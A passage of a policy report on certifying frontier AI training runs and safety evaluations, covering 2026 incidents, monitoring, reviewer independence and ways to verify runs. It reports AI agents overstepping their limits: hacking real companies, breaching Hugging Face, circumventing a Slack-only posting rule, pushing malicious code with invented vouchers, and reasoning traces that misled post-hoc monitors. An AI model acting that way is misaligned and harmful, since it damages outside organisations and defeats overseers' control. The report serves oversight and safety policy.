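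Other developers had similar problems at Irregular. Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. OpenAI also acknowledged a case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, as software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog.

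The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

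Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 attempts (about 21 per cent). The attempts were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. This percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere.

### A correct plan and the wrong system

Suppose Anthropic had certified the Irregular tests from their written plan. An officer could have honestly signed a statement that the model would have no internet access, and a reviewer who read the plan could have agreed. The certificate would have described a lawful test, but the contractor started machines that had internet access.

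AISI's system, by contrast, matched its plan. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had accepted the risk when models were less capable. It admits it did not reconsider that decision soon enough. OpenAI had tested its barrier, which still had flaws that nobody knew about. The table shows why these failures call for different checks.

| Case | Planned internet access | Actual access | Most useful check |
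|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic at Irregular | None | Open from the start | Test of the live network at launch |
| AISI | Open | Open | Review of the plan, with monitoring during the test |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | None for the agents | Agents got past the barrier | Monitoring, and a firm rule for stopping |

A certificate for an evaluation therefore needs a second check shortly before the test begins. Somebody should try to connect to the outside from every machine the model can use, including the targets. Software can compare the network settings, the model version and the list of disabled safeguards with those in the certificate. The testers should also stage a violation to check that the monitor raises an alarm and the stop control works. If anything differs from the certificate, the test should not start.

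Watching the model in a few trial attempts can't replace testing the network. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 of the attempts it first reviewed. If every attempt carried that risk, a rehearsal of 300 attempts would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of producing a break-in. Trying to connect directly would probably have shown within minutes that the network was open.

Testers should repeat the launch check every time they start the evaluation, because the outside world changes too. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Irregular says someone can register such a name after designers finish a test. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that Irregular gave three incompatible explanations for the overlap, and that outsiders could not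 check anything in its account. A dated record of the launch check would have helped to establish how the overlap arose.

### A certificate for a hacking test

Suppose the developer in the example hires a contractor to test a checkpoint's hacking skill on 200 tasks, with 50 attempts at each, or 10,000 attempts in all. The certificate could contain the following items.

| Item | Statement in the certificate | Check at launch |
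|---|---|---|
| Targets and consent | Twelve simulated machines, whose owner has agreed in writing | No target shares a name or address with a real outside system |
| Network scope | No outside connection except to the model itself | Attempts to connect elsewhere fail from every machine |
| Safeguards disabled | The filter that blocks hacking requests is off, and all others stay on | Settings match the list |
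| Monitoring | Software watches actions, reasoning and network traffic as they happen | A staged violation raises an alarm |
| Stopping conditions | Any contact with an outside system ends the whole test | The staged violation stops a trial attempt |
| Person able to stop | A named engineer on every shift, who needs nobody's permission | Each engineer uses the stop control once |
| Notice | The owner of any outside system touched hears within 24 hours | Staff have a contact list and know who will call |

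Both the developer and the contractor should sign the certification. Anthropic attributes the open network partly to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and a contractor that has to sign a statement about the network has a good reason to check it. The contractor can vouch for its machines, but the developer has to vouch for the model and its safeguards.

Both the certificate and the instructions to the model should state the permitted targets. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the model could attack. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. A false claim about the environment gives the model a reason to treat a real company as part of the exercise.

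Someone also has to check the task materials for instructions that contradict the certificate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the company told a model to post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, and the model got around its restrictions to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

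Anthropic asks partners to have the model itself look for weaknesses in the network before the evaluation, and then try to get out. Partners run this test under close supervision and without internet access, preferably inside a second isolated environment. It provides better evidence than a test by engineers alone, but it cannot rule out that the model would occasionally get out.

A vague entry such as "safeguards reduced" would hide important differences. Anthropic's models were tested without their classifiers but kept their safety training, which makes them less risky to test than versions trained to comply with every request. Testers can also leave on any safeguard that does not interfere with the measurement. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape the test environment. Testers can still measure how well a model attacks the permitted machines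 while that classifier is running.

The monitor needs access to network traffic, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's reasoning after an attempt has ended, and found they would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

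Stopping conditions should leave as little as possible to judgement during the test. OpenAI's responders knew in June that agents were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended, but let the evaluation continue. If the company had specified beforehand that any unauthorised communication between agents would end the test, the staff on call would not have had to decide whether to stop it. The rules for changes to training runs should then apply, so that a test stopped for a breach needs a new certificate before it resumes.

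The tester should also confirm that every task has a solution within the permitted scope, or else limit the time allowed and let the model give up. Both OpenAI and AISI found that agents went further outside their limits when they could find no legitimate solution. In some of AISI's attempts, an error in the prompt had made the task look impossible.

Finally, the developer should prepare to notify people it has never dealt with. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, neither of which had noticed the break-in. Those organisations could have changed their passwords three days sooner if Anthropic had told them at once, and months sooner if it had detected the earliest break-ins when they happened.

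### What the developers changed

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development for safety reasons.

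OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It monitors every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

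This reverses the usual burden of proof, because the test stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. But up to an hour could pass between the first suspicious action and the pause. The malicious package that Claude published was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. If there is an obvious breach, such as an outside connection, software should stop the test without waiting for anyone, as Anthropic's new classifier does. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

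OpenAI says that if its monitors had been running on that evaluation, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors.

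Monitoring a single evaluation would add little cost. If each of the 10,000 attempts in the example uses a million tokens, the model generates 10^10 tokens at about 8×10^11 FLOP each, or 8×10^21 FLOP. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. If they ran at 4 per cent of their peak speed, a tenth of the rate assumed for the training run, the test would cost about $110,000 and monitoring would add $22,000. Reinforcement learning is more expensive to monitor because the model generates far more text. The planned stage in the example uses 7.2×10^24 FLOP for generation, so monitoring would add about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, at a cost of between $2 million and $20 million, depending on the chips' efficiency.

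Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including checking the network configuration before every evaluation. The list contains much of what a certificate would, but Anthropic sets this condition itself and can change it.

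Anthropic had already tried something like certification in April. It froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them for problems, and required every repaired environment to be "re-certified" before it could be used in another training run. Some bad environments stayed in use anyway because human reviewers had wrongly dismissed the automated warnings about them.

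AISI is adding real-time monitoring to its evaluations and tighter network controls to its simulated networks. Its staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default.

### The cost of delaying a safety test

Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release and which safeguards it needs. If certification delays an evaluation by a month, the developer may have to make those decisions with less information, or keep training a model whose abilities nobody has measured. Too much paperwork could also lead companies to test less.

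The timing matters most for checkpoint tests. The developer in the example promised to test its model after every 10^25 FLOP, or about every six days. If each test needed a week of review, the next checkpoint would be ready before the developer could test the last one. It could avoid this by certifying the whole series of tests before training starts and repeating only the launch check for each checkpoint. If the evaluation environment still isn't ready when the first test is due, the developer should pause training rather than skip the test. Idle chips would cost it $2.4 million a day, which is a strong reason to prepare the environment early.

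Some evaluations need no certificate of this kind. For example, a model answering multiple-choice chemistry questions without tools or network access cannot enter anyone's computer.

A safe test may also be less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it, and a model confined to a closed network might appear less capable than it is. Testers can supply local copies of the tools and documents the model needs, but must then secure the service that provides them. If a test requires the internet, Anthropic proposes to work with the evaluator beforehand to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. If they can't, a less accurate measurement is better than a test on people who never agreed to it.

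The incidents also delayed safety work. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and AISI stopped every evaluation related to its incident. On 18 August OpenAI still had many Astra training and evaluation jobs on hold while it moved them to more secure environments, though it was moving safety work first. A half-hour launch check would cause a much shorter delay, and would probably have prevented the break-ins that Anthropic traced to open networks at Irregular.

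The same argument is weaker for OpenAI's incident. Finding unknown flaws in a barrier can take weeks, and testers may still miss some. A sensible rule would require this testing once for each new environment and again after any major change. For an urgent evaluation, such as one on a checkpoint with an unexpectedly high hacking score, the developer could use a physically disconnected network and start after only the launch check.

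## Who should review a certificate, and what makes the review reliable?

The best reviewer of a run certificate is probably an outside expert who already works inside the developer, as long as someone other than the developer chooses and pays the expert and a government agency can refuse the run. No such arrangement exists as of December 2026. OpenAI has the most detailed process for reviewing a run in advance, but its own executives do the reviewing.

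### OpenAI's safety cases for reinforcement learning

OpenAI published guidelines on 28 September 2026, shortly after it paused training of its most capable models because an agent got past its internet restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

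卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the process. The team planning the run writes a case covering three safeguards, which are training the model to behave, isolating it, and monitoring it during the run. For example, the team has to look for tasks on which a model could score well by cheating, and repair them. The run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

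The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports two other recommendations that would help anyone who had to check the case later. Developers should store records of what agents did where nobody can overwrite them. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks the run.

Another team member then looks for weaknesses in the case and writes a dissenting report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. In the example run, the dissenter might argue that the engineers' 300 failed escape attempts are too few to show that the barrier holds. The team could respond by physically disconnecting the network or explaining why it thinks monitoring is enough.

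The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and both count in their performance review.

Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check its claims. The company must also prepare a plan to pause every affected run, and start it if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for instance to generate data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects.

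The prepared pause would be worth copying into any law on run certificates. Staff who find a flaw on day 20 would then only have to show that it might undermine the case, rather than argue for stopping while the chips are running.

OpenAI adopted these guidelines voluntarily and can change them. They set no external limit, so the reviewers decide how much risk is acceptable. They also cover only reinforcement learning, so the example's pre-training run would not need a safety case, although the later reinforcement-learning stage would.

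OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, three days after publishing guidelines that it was still putting into practice. It now requires an approved safety case for every job in which a model acts as an agent, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that safety cases and stronger evidence requirements have slowed its releases. A model also has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own conduct, and outsiders have little means of checking them.

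### Four possible reviewers

A law could assign certificate review to an internal board, an embedded evaluator, a paid auditor or a government agency. The table compares them as they work today.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed | Power to stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal board | Low, because the company appoints the members | Potentially complete | High | Days | Yes, if the company gives members a veto |
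| Embedded evaluator | Moderate, because the company agrees the terms | Wide at best, with exclusions | High | Days for someone already inside, otherwise weeks or months | None so far |
| Paid auditor | Low if the company chooses and pays | Whatever the contract allows | Varies | Weeks | None, beyond refusing to approve |
| Government agency | High towards the company, lower towards politicians | Mostly voluntary in the US and Britain, compulsory on request in the EU | High in a few specialist bodies | Slow without a deadline | Only what the law provides, which does not yet include refusing a run |

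An internal board can act fastest because its members already know the systems and don't have to negotiate access to confidential information. But they also share the company's interest in finishing the run. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* relays a *New York Times* account of emails in which two OpenAI employees warned senior managers that nobody was monitoring models properly during safety tests. Executives told them to move the tests along as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The two employees said the company did not add the protections they wanted.

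In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Individual vetoes are an improvement. Under the September guidelines, a chief scientist who wants to go ahead cannot outvote a head of safety who doesn't. But everyone with a veto is a senior manager. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff so that one level of management does not hold all the power.

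Government testers can be highly skilled. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. Its experts then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. But CAISI did this under a voluntary agreement and could not have stopped OpenAI from training anything.

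States can also go to court. In September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards, according to thezvi. A court can be independent and powerful, but it knows little about a run and usually learns of a problem late.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI that day.

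The comparison with banking makes embedded evaluators look slightly more powerful than they are. A bank supervisor works for a public authority that can punish the bank, while an embedded evaluator works for an organisation that the AI company has invited in. Amodei's later principles for legislation would give licensed third parties more power, but his September pledge gives the evaluators no power over whether a run starts.

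In October, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that METR's staff would get office space, hardware and access to internal tools. Anthropic told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak.

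That exception matters for a run certificate because an evaluator who can't see how many parameters the model uses for each token can't check the compute estimate with the architecture-based formula. The evaluator has to work from chip records instead. The developer could solve this by showing the relevant numbers to one named evaluator without revealing the rest of the design.

OpenAI had tried the idea before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but somebody accompanied them on site and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, so the access was enough to be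 useful. OpenAI told them it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from the evaluators. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions. A regulator relying on the summary would not have known what was missing.

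On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and will have access to safety-case documentation, so its work is the closest of the four to a review of the September process.

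OpenAI describes this as "deep access", which may include source code, training data, checkpoints and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But assessors get much less access than employees do. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

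Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can also approve the members of the research teams in many cases. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but METR itself has set a higher standard than these agreements meet. In October it wrote that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

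A more basic gap, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first job on Amodei's list and is the one most like reviewing a certificate.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some of the November terms are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it.

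These assessments take a long time for a review that must finish before a run starts. Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks, as long as the example run, and Apollo's lasts nearly three times as long. An evaluator who started from nothing for every certificate would either delay the run by months or skip most of the work. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood's researchers had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Evaluators who are on site all year could learn the systems once and then check each new plan in days.

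### Auditors the company chooses

The White House and leading AI companies released the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in autumn 2026. It appears to be the agreement that OpenAI calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and cites as one reason for its November assessments. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, a company has four duties under the commitment: have "robust internal controls", empower an internal team to apply them, hire an external auditor to assess both the controls and the team, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports.

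The commitment is voluntary, requires no government licence, and lets each company pick its own auditor. Cato likes this flexibility and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that breaks its public promise. But it criticizes the document for not specifying who decides whether controls are robust, which sanctions the government could use, or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. The commitment also does not require an auditor to approve a run before it starts.

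State legislators have started to regulate auditors. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature and were on their way to Governor Newsom (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). AB 1405 would create a registration scheme for AI auditors, with rules on independence, transparency and accountability. SB 813 would set up a process for designating organisations qualified to assess AI risks. A regulator needs a list of auditors to call on and a way to strike off those who sign false reports, and a registry would provide both.

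OpenAI has also supported Illinois SB 315. Illinois and New York have taken up frameworks similar to California's SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026). These frameworks rely on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and give government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. The report says California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators for this to work.

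That supply is small, and the people in it change jobs. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives companies' risk summaries under SB 53. Even if nobody has behaved badly, an auditor who may want a job at the developer next year has a reason to keep on good terms with it.

Companies can have similar reasons. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour, but a firm is not an ideal judge of work by a company that has offered to buy it.

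### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and the plants used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

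The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians did back-checks, repeating the auditor's measurements at some of the plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants also polluted modestly less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. The legal limits had not changed, so the plants probably cut their pollution because they knew auditors would now report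 the truth.

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer creates the same conflict of interest, so paying reviewers from a central fund should help. Developers could pay a levy based on the size of their runs, and a public body could hire the reviewers. At 1 per cent of compute costs, the example run would contribute $1 million, enough to pay several specialists for a year. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint standards body for early 2027. That body could manage the fund, but the companies being reviewed should not control the fund.

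Random assignment of auditors is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors who could do the same job. Perhaps five to ten American companies develop frontier models, and the few organisations that can assess them have different specialities. Rotating these organisations between competitors would also spread trade secrets, and AI companies already worry that evaluators will take information to rivals. A public body could still choose the reviewer and let a developer object to one with a documented conflict of interest.

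Back-checks work well for some claims in a certificate. A second reviewer can recalculate the 7.2×10^25 FLOP, recount the reserved chips and try again to reach the internet from the training network. A second reviewer can't check in the same way whether the model will escape next month, because the first reviewer had nothing to measure. Two reviewers who agreed on that question might share the same mistake.

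AI runs are also rare, so occasional back-checks would deter less. If a second reviewer independently rechecks each certificate with a probability of 20 per cent, an auditor who falsifies ten certificates has about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding every recheck. An auditor who falsifies only four, the number a developer might need in a year, has a 41 per cent chance. A regulator with so few certificates should recheck all of them, at least on compute and network access.

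The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Copying central payment alone may not produce the same results.

### Criticism of safety cases

An honest, well-paid reviewer can still approve a bad argument. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this problem with safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), before anyone proposed them for frontier AI. In her view, people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

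In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the people who prepared it missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the document largely as paperwork. An independent adviser took part and did not catch the errors.

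*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which seeks to rethink the foundations of frontier AI safety cases, defines a safety case in terms of whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. That definition fits a training run badly, because the system does not exist when the developer writes the case, and it changes throughout the run. thezvi has a related worry about OpenAI's guidelines. A list of known dangers with a safeguard against each offers no protection against a danger that nobody listed, though the list may look complete, and a sufficiently intelligent model might find such a danger.

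Defenders of safety cases can accept much of this. Buhl and colleagues start from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop and deploy, and they count training as part of development. A developer that starts a run without a safety case still relies on assumptions about the network, the monitor and the model, but nobody can challenge them because they aren't written down. Haddon-Cave could at least use the Nimrod's safety case to trace what its writers had assumed.

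OpenAI's dissenting report is a direct answer to Leveson because it gives one person the job of attacking the case. It would be a better answer if that person came from outside the company, since a colleague who may need the training team's help on the next project has a reason to find only small problems. The firing of three safety researchers at OpenAI, reported in October, may also discourage frank dissent. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation.

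This criticism is another reason to keep the certificate separate from the safety case. A reviewer of the safety case should publish the main disagreements rather than simply state approval, because approval alone would suggest more certainty than anyone has.

### Access, deadlines and penalties

A law on run certificates should give reviewers a minimum level of access that the developer can't negotiate down. For the example run, this would include the run plan, the numbers needed for both compute formulas, the chip records, the live network and the incident log. Later technical checks on the run will need many of the same records. Reviewers should also be able to speak privately with any employee, because an engineer may know about a plan to extend the run that isn't in the certificate. If the developer withholds something for security reasons, the reviewer should list it in the report to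 the regulator, along with the claims it affects.

The embedded evaluator should examine the plan, and the government agency should make the final decision. Evaluators know the systems better, but a private organisation with the power to halt a rival's client would attract lawsuits and suspicion. An agency can also answer for its decision in court. The evaluator needs one power of its own, to impose a hold of perhaps three days when it finds a false statement, while the agency decides what to do. This division of work risks repeating a problem seen with the 737 MAX, where reviewers working on the regulator's behalf knew things that the regulator didn't. Evaluators should therefore report directly to the agency and send the developer a copy.

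Reviewers need deadlines because every day of delay costs the developer in the example $2.4 million in idle chips. A reviewer who has already seen a draft could have three working days to check the final version. The law also has to say what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline:

- **Compute claims.** The run may start, as a drug trial may after 30 days. The arithmetic is simple, the automatic stop is in place, and the agency can still halt the run before it reaches the cap.
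- **Tools and network access.** The run must wait, because a break-in can happen within hours and nobody can undo it. The developer can start on work that doesn't involve tools in the meantime.

A slow agency could use the second rule to block runs without giving a reason. To prevent that, the rules could send the case to a second reviewer after a week and require the agency to explain the delay publicly. A week's wait would cost up to $16.8 million, so developers would have good reason to demand an explanation.

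The penalty for a false certificate has to exceed what the developer gains by lying. If G is the gain, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the fine, a fine deters a developer that cares only about money when

p × F > G.

Suppose an honest certificate would reveal a weak barrier and delay the example run by 30 days, at a cost of $72 million. If a dishonest certificate had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $144 million to deter the company. If thorough back-checks raised that chance to 90 per cent, $80 million would be enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53 is far too small, and even a fine of 10 per cent of the run's compute cost, as in the vetoed SB 1047, would be only about $10 million. A fine based on turnover, like the EU's, could be large enough. Companies also fear for their reputations, so a smaller fine may be enough,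 but a legislature shouldn't depend on that.

The officer who signs a certificate should be personally liable for any statement they knew was false or made no attempt to check. An officer who makes an honest mistake and corrects it promptly should face no personal penalty, since the threat of one would discourage people from signing and give those who did sign a reason to hide their errors. Employees who report a false certificate to the agency need protection from dismissal. Auditors who knowingly approve a false certificate should lose their registration, which would probably hurt a firm with few possible clients more than a fine would.

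## How can an outsider check that the run matched its certificate?

The fine needed to deter a false certificate depends on how likely the developer is to get caught, which depends on what a verifier can find out about a run once it has started.

As of December 2026, a verifier can count chips, compare files with fingerprints published before the run, and repeat parts of the training. Researchers have tested this last method mainly on small models. They have also designed chips and mathematical proofs that would verify a run without revealing trade secrets, but nobody has built either for a run as large as the example.

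### Fixing the plan in advance

A verifier first needs to know that the developer hasn't rewritten the plan afterwards. The developer can show this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. In the example, the developer would publish a hash of the run plan the day before launch. If it later gave the verifier a plan for 4.2×10^13 tokens instead of 3×10^13, that plan's hash would not match the published one.

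The developer should add a long random number to the plan before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could guess the contents and test each guess against the published hash.

The developer should also hash the software, the starting weights and the training data. For the data, it can use a hash tree, which combines the hashes of millions of documents into one hash. The developer can then reveal a single document and prove that it belonged to the collection, while keeping the rest secret.

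All this takes very little effort, and any developer could do it now. But it only proves that the plan existed before the run. The engineers could publish the hash of one plan and carry out another.

### Repeating parts of the run

The verifier can check that the run followed the plan by repeating some of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a transcript of the training data in the order used, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way. A verifier can start from one checkpoint, train on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

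The example run lasts about 1,000 hours. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, the procedure works like this:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it saves it.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some of the 1,000 hour-long segments at random. The developer must not know the choice earlier, or it could keep honest records for those segments alone.
3. The developer hands over the starting checkpoint, data and settings for each chosen segment, and the verifier compares them with the published hashes.
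4. The verifier repeats the hour of training and compares the result with the declared checkpoint.

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5 per cent of the segments are false, 59 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it.

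A single false segment is much harder to find. If one segment in 1,000 is false, a verifier who repeats 59 at random has only about a 6 per cent chance of including it, and would have to repeat 950 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. Random checks therefore work well for a compute cap, because a developer needs a lot of extra training to gain much from cheating, but they are a poor way to find a single hour in which somebody connected the model to the internet.

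Repeating 59 hours of the example run would cost about $5.9 million. The developer could cut this to $590,000 by saving a checkpoint every six minutes, which would make each segment a tenth as long. On a separate cluster of 1,000 chips, the 59 short checks would take about 12 days, compared with four months for the hour-long ones. The developer would have to store 10,000 checkpoints, each with about 800 gigabytes of weights, or 8 million gigabytes in all. The verifier also needs the training software's internal records, which are several times larger.

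The verifier would see some of the company's most valuable secrets, including weights, data and code. A domestic regulator could supervise the checks inside the developer's own data centre, so the secrets would not have to leave it. Rival countries would need a cluster that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

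### Faked training records

A dishonest developer might invent a transcript that leads to the right final weights. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud look for ways to catch this without repeating the whole run. They use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model.

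A cheat could start the fake run from weights already close to the finished model, or craft training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues would prevent both by calculating a number from the hash of the dataset and using it to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single document would change the starting weights and the order, so the cheat could not tailor the documents to the weights.

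Their second defence uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 2.00. If a document's loss falls from 2.00 at one checkpoint to 1.95 at the next, M rises from 0 to 0.05, which suggests that the model trained on the document between the two. Over many documents, these jumps should occur in the intervals where the transcript lists the documents.

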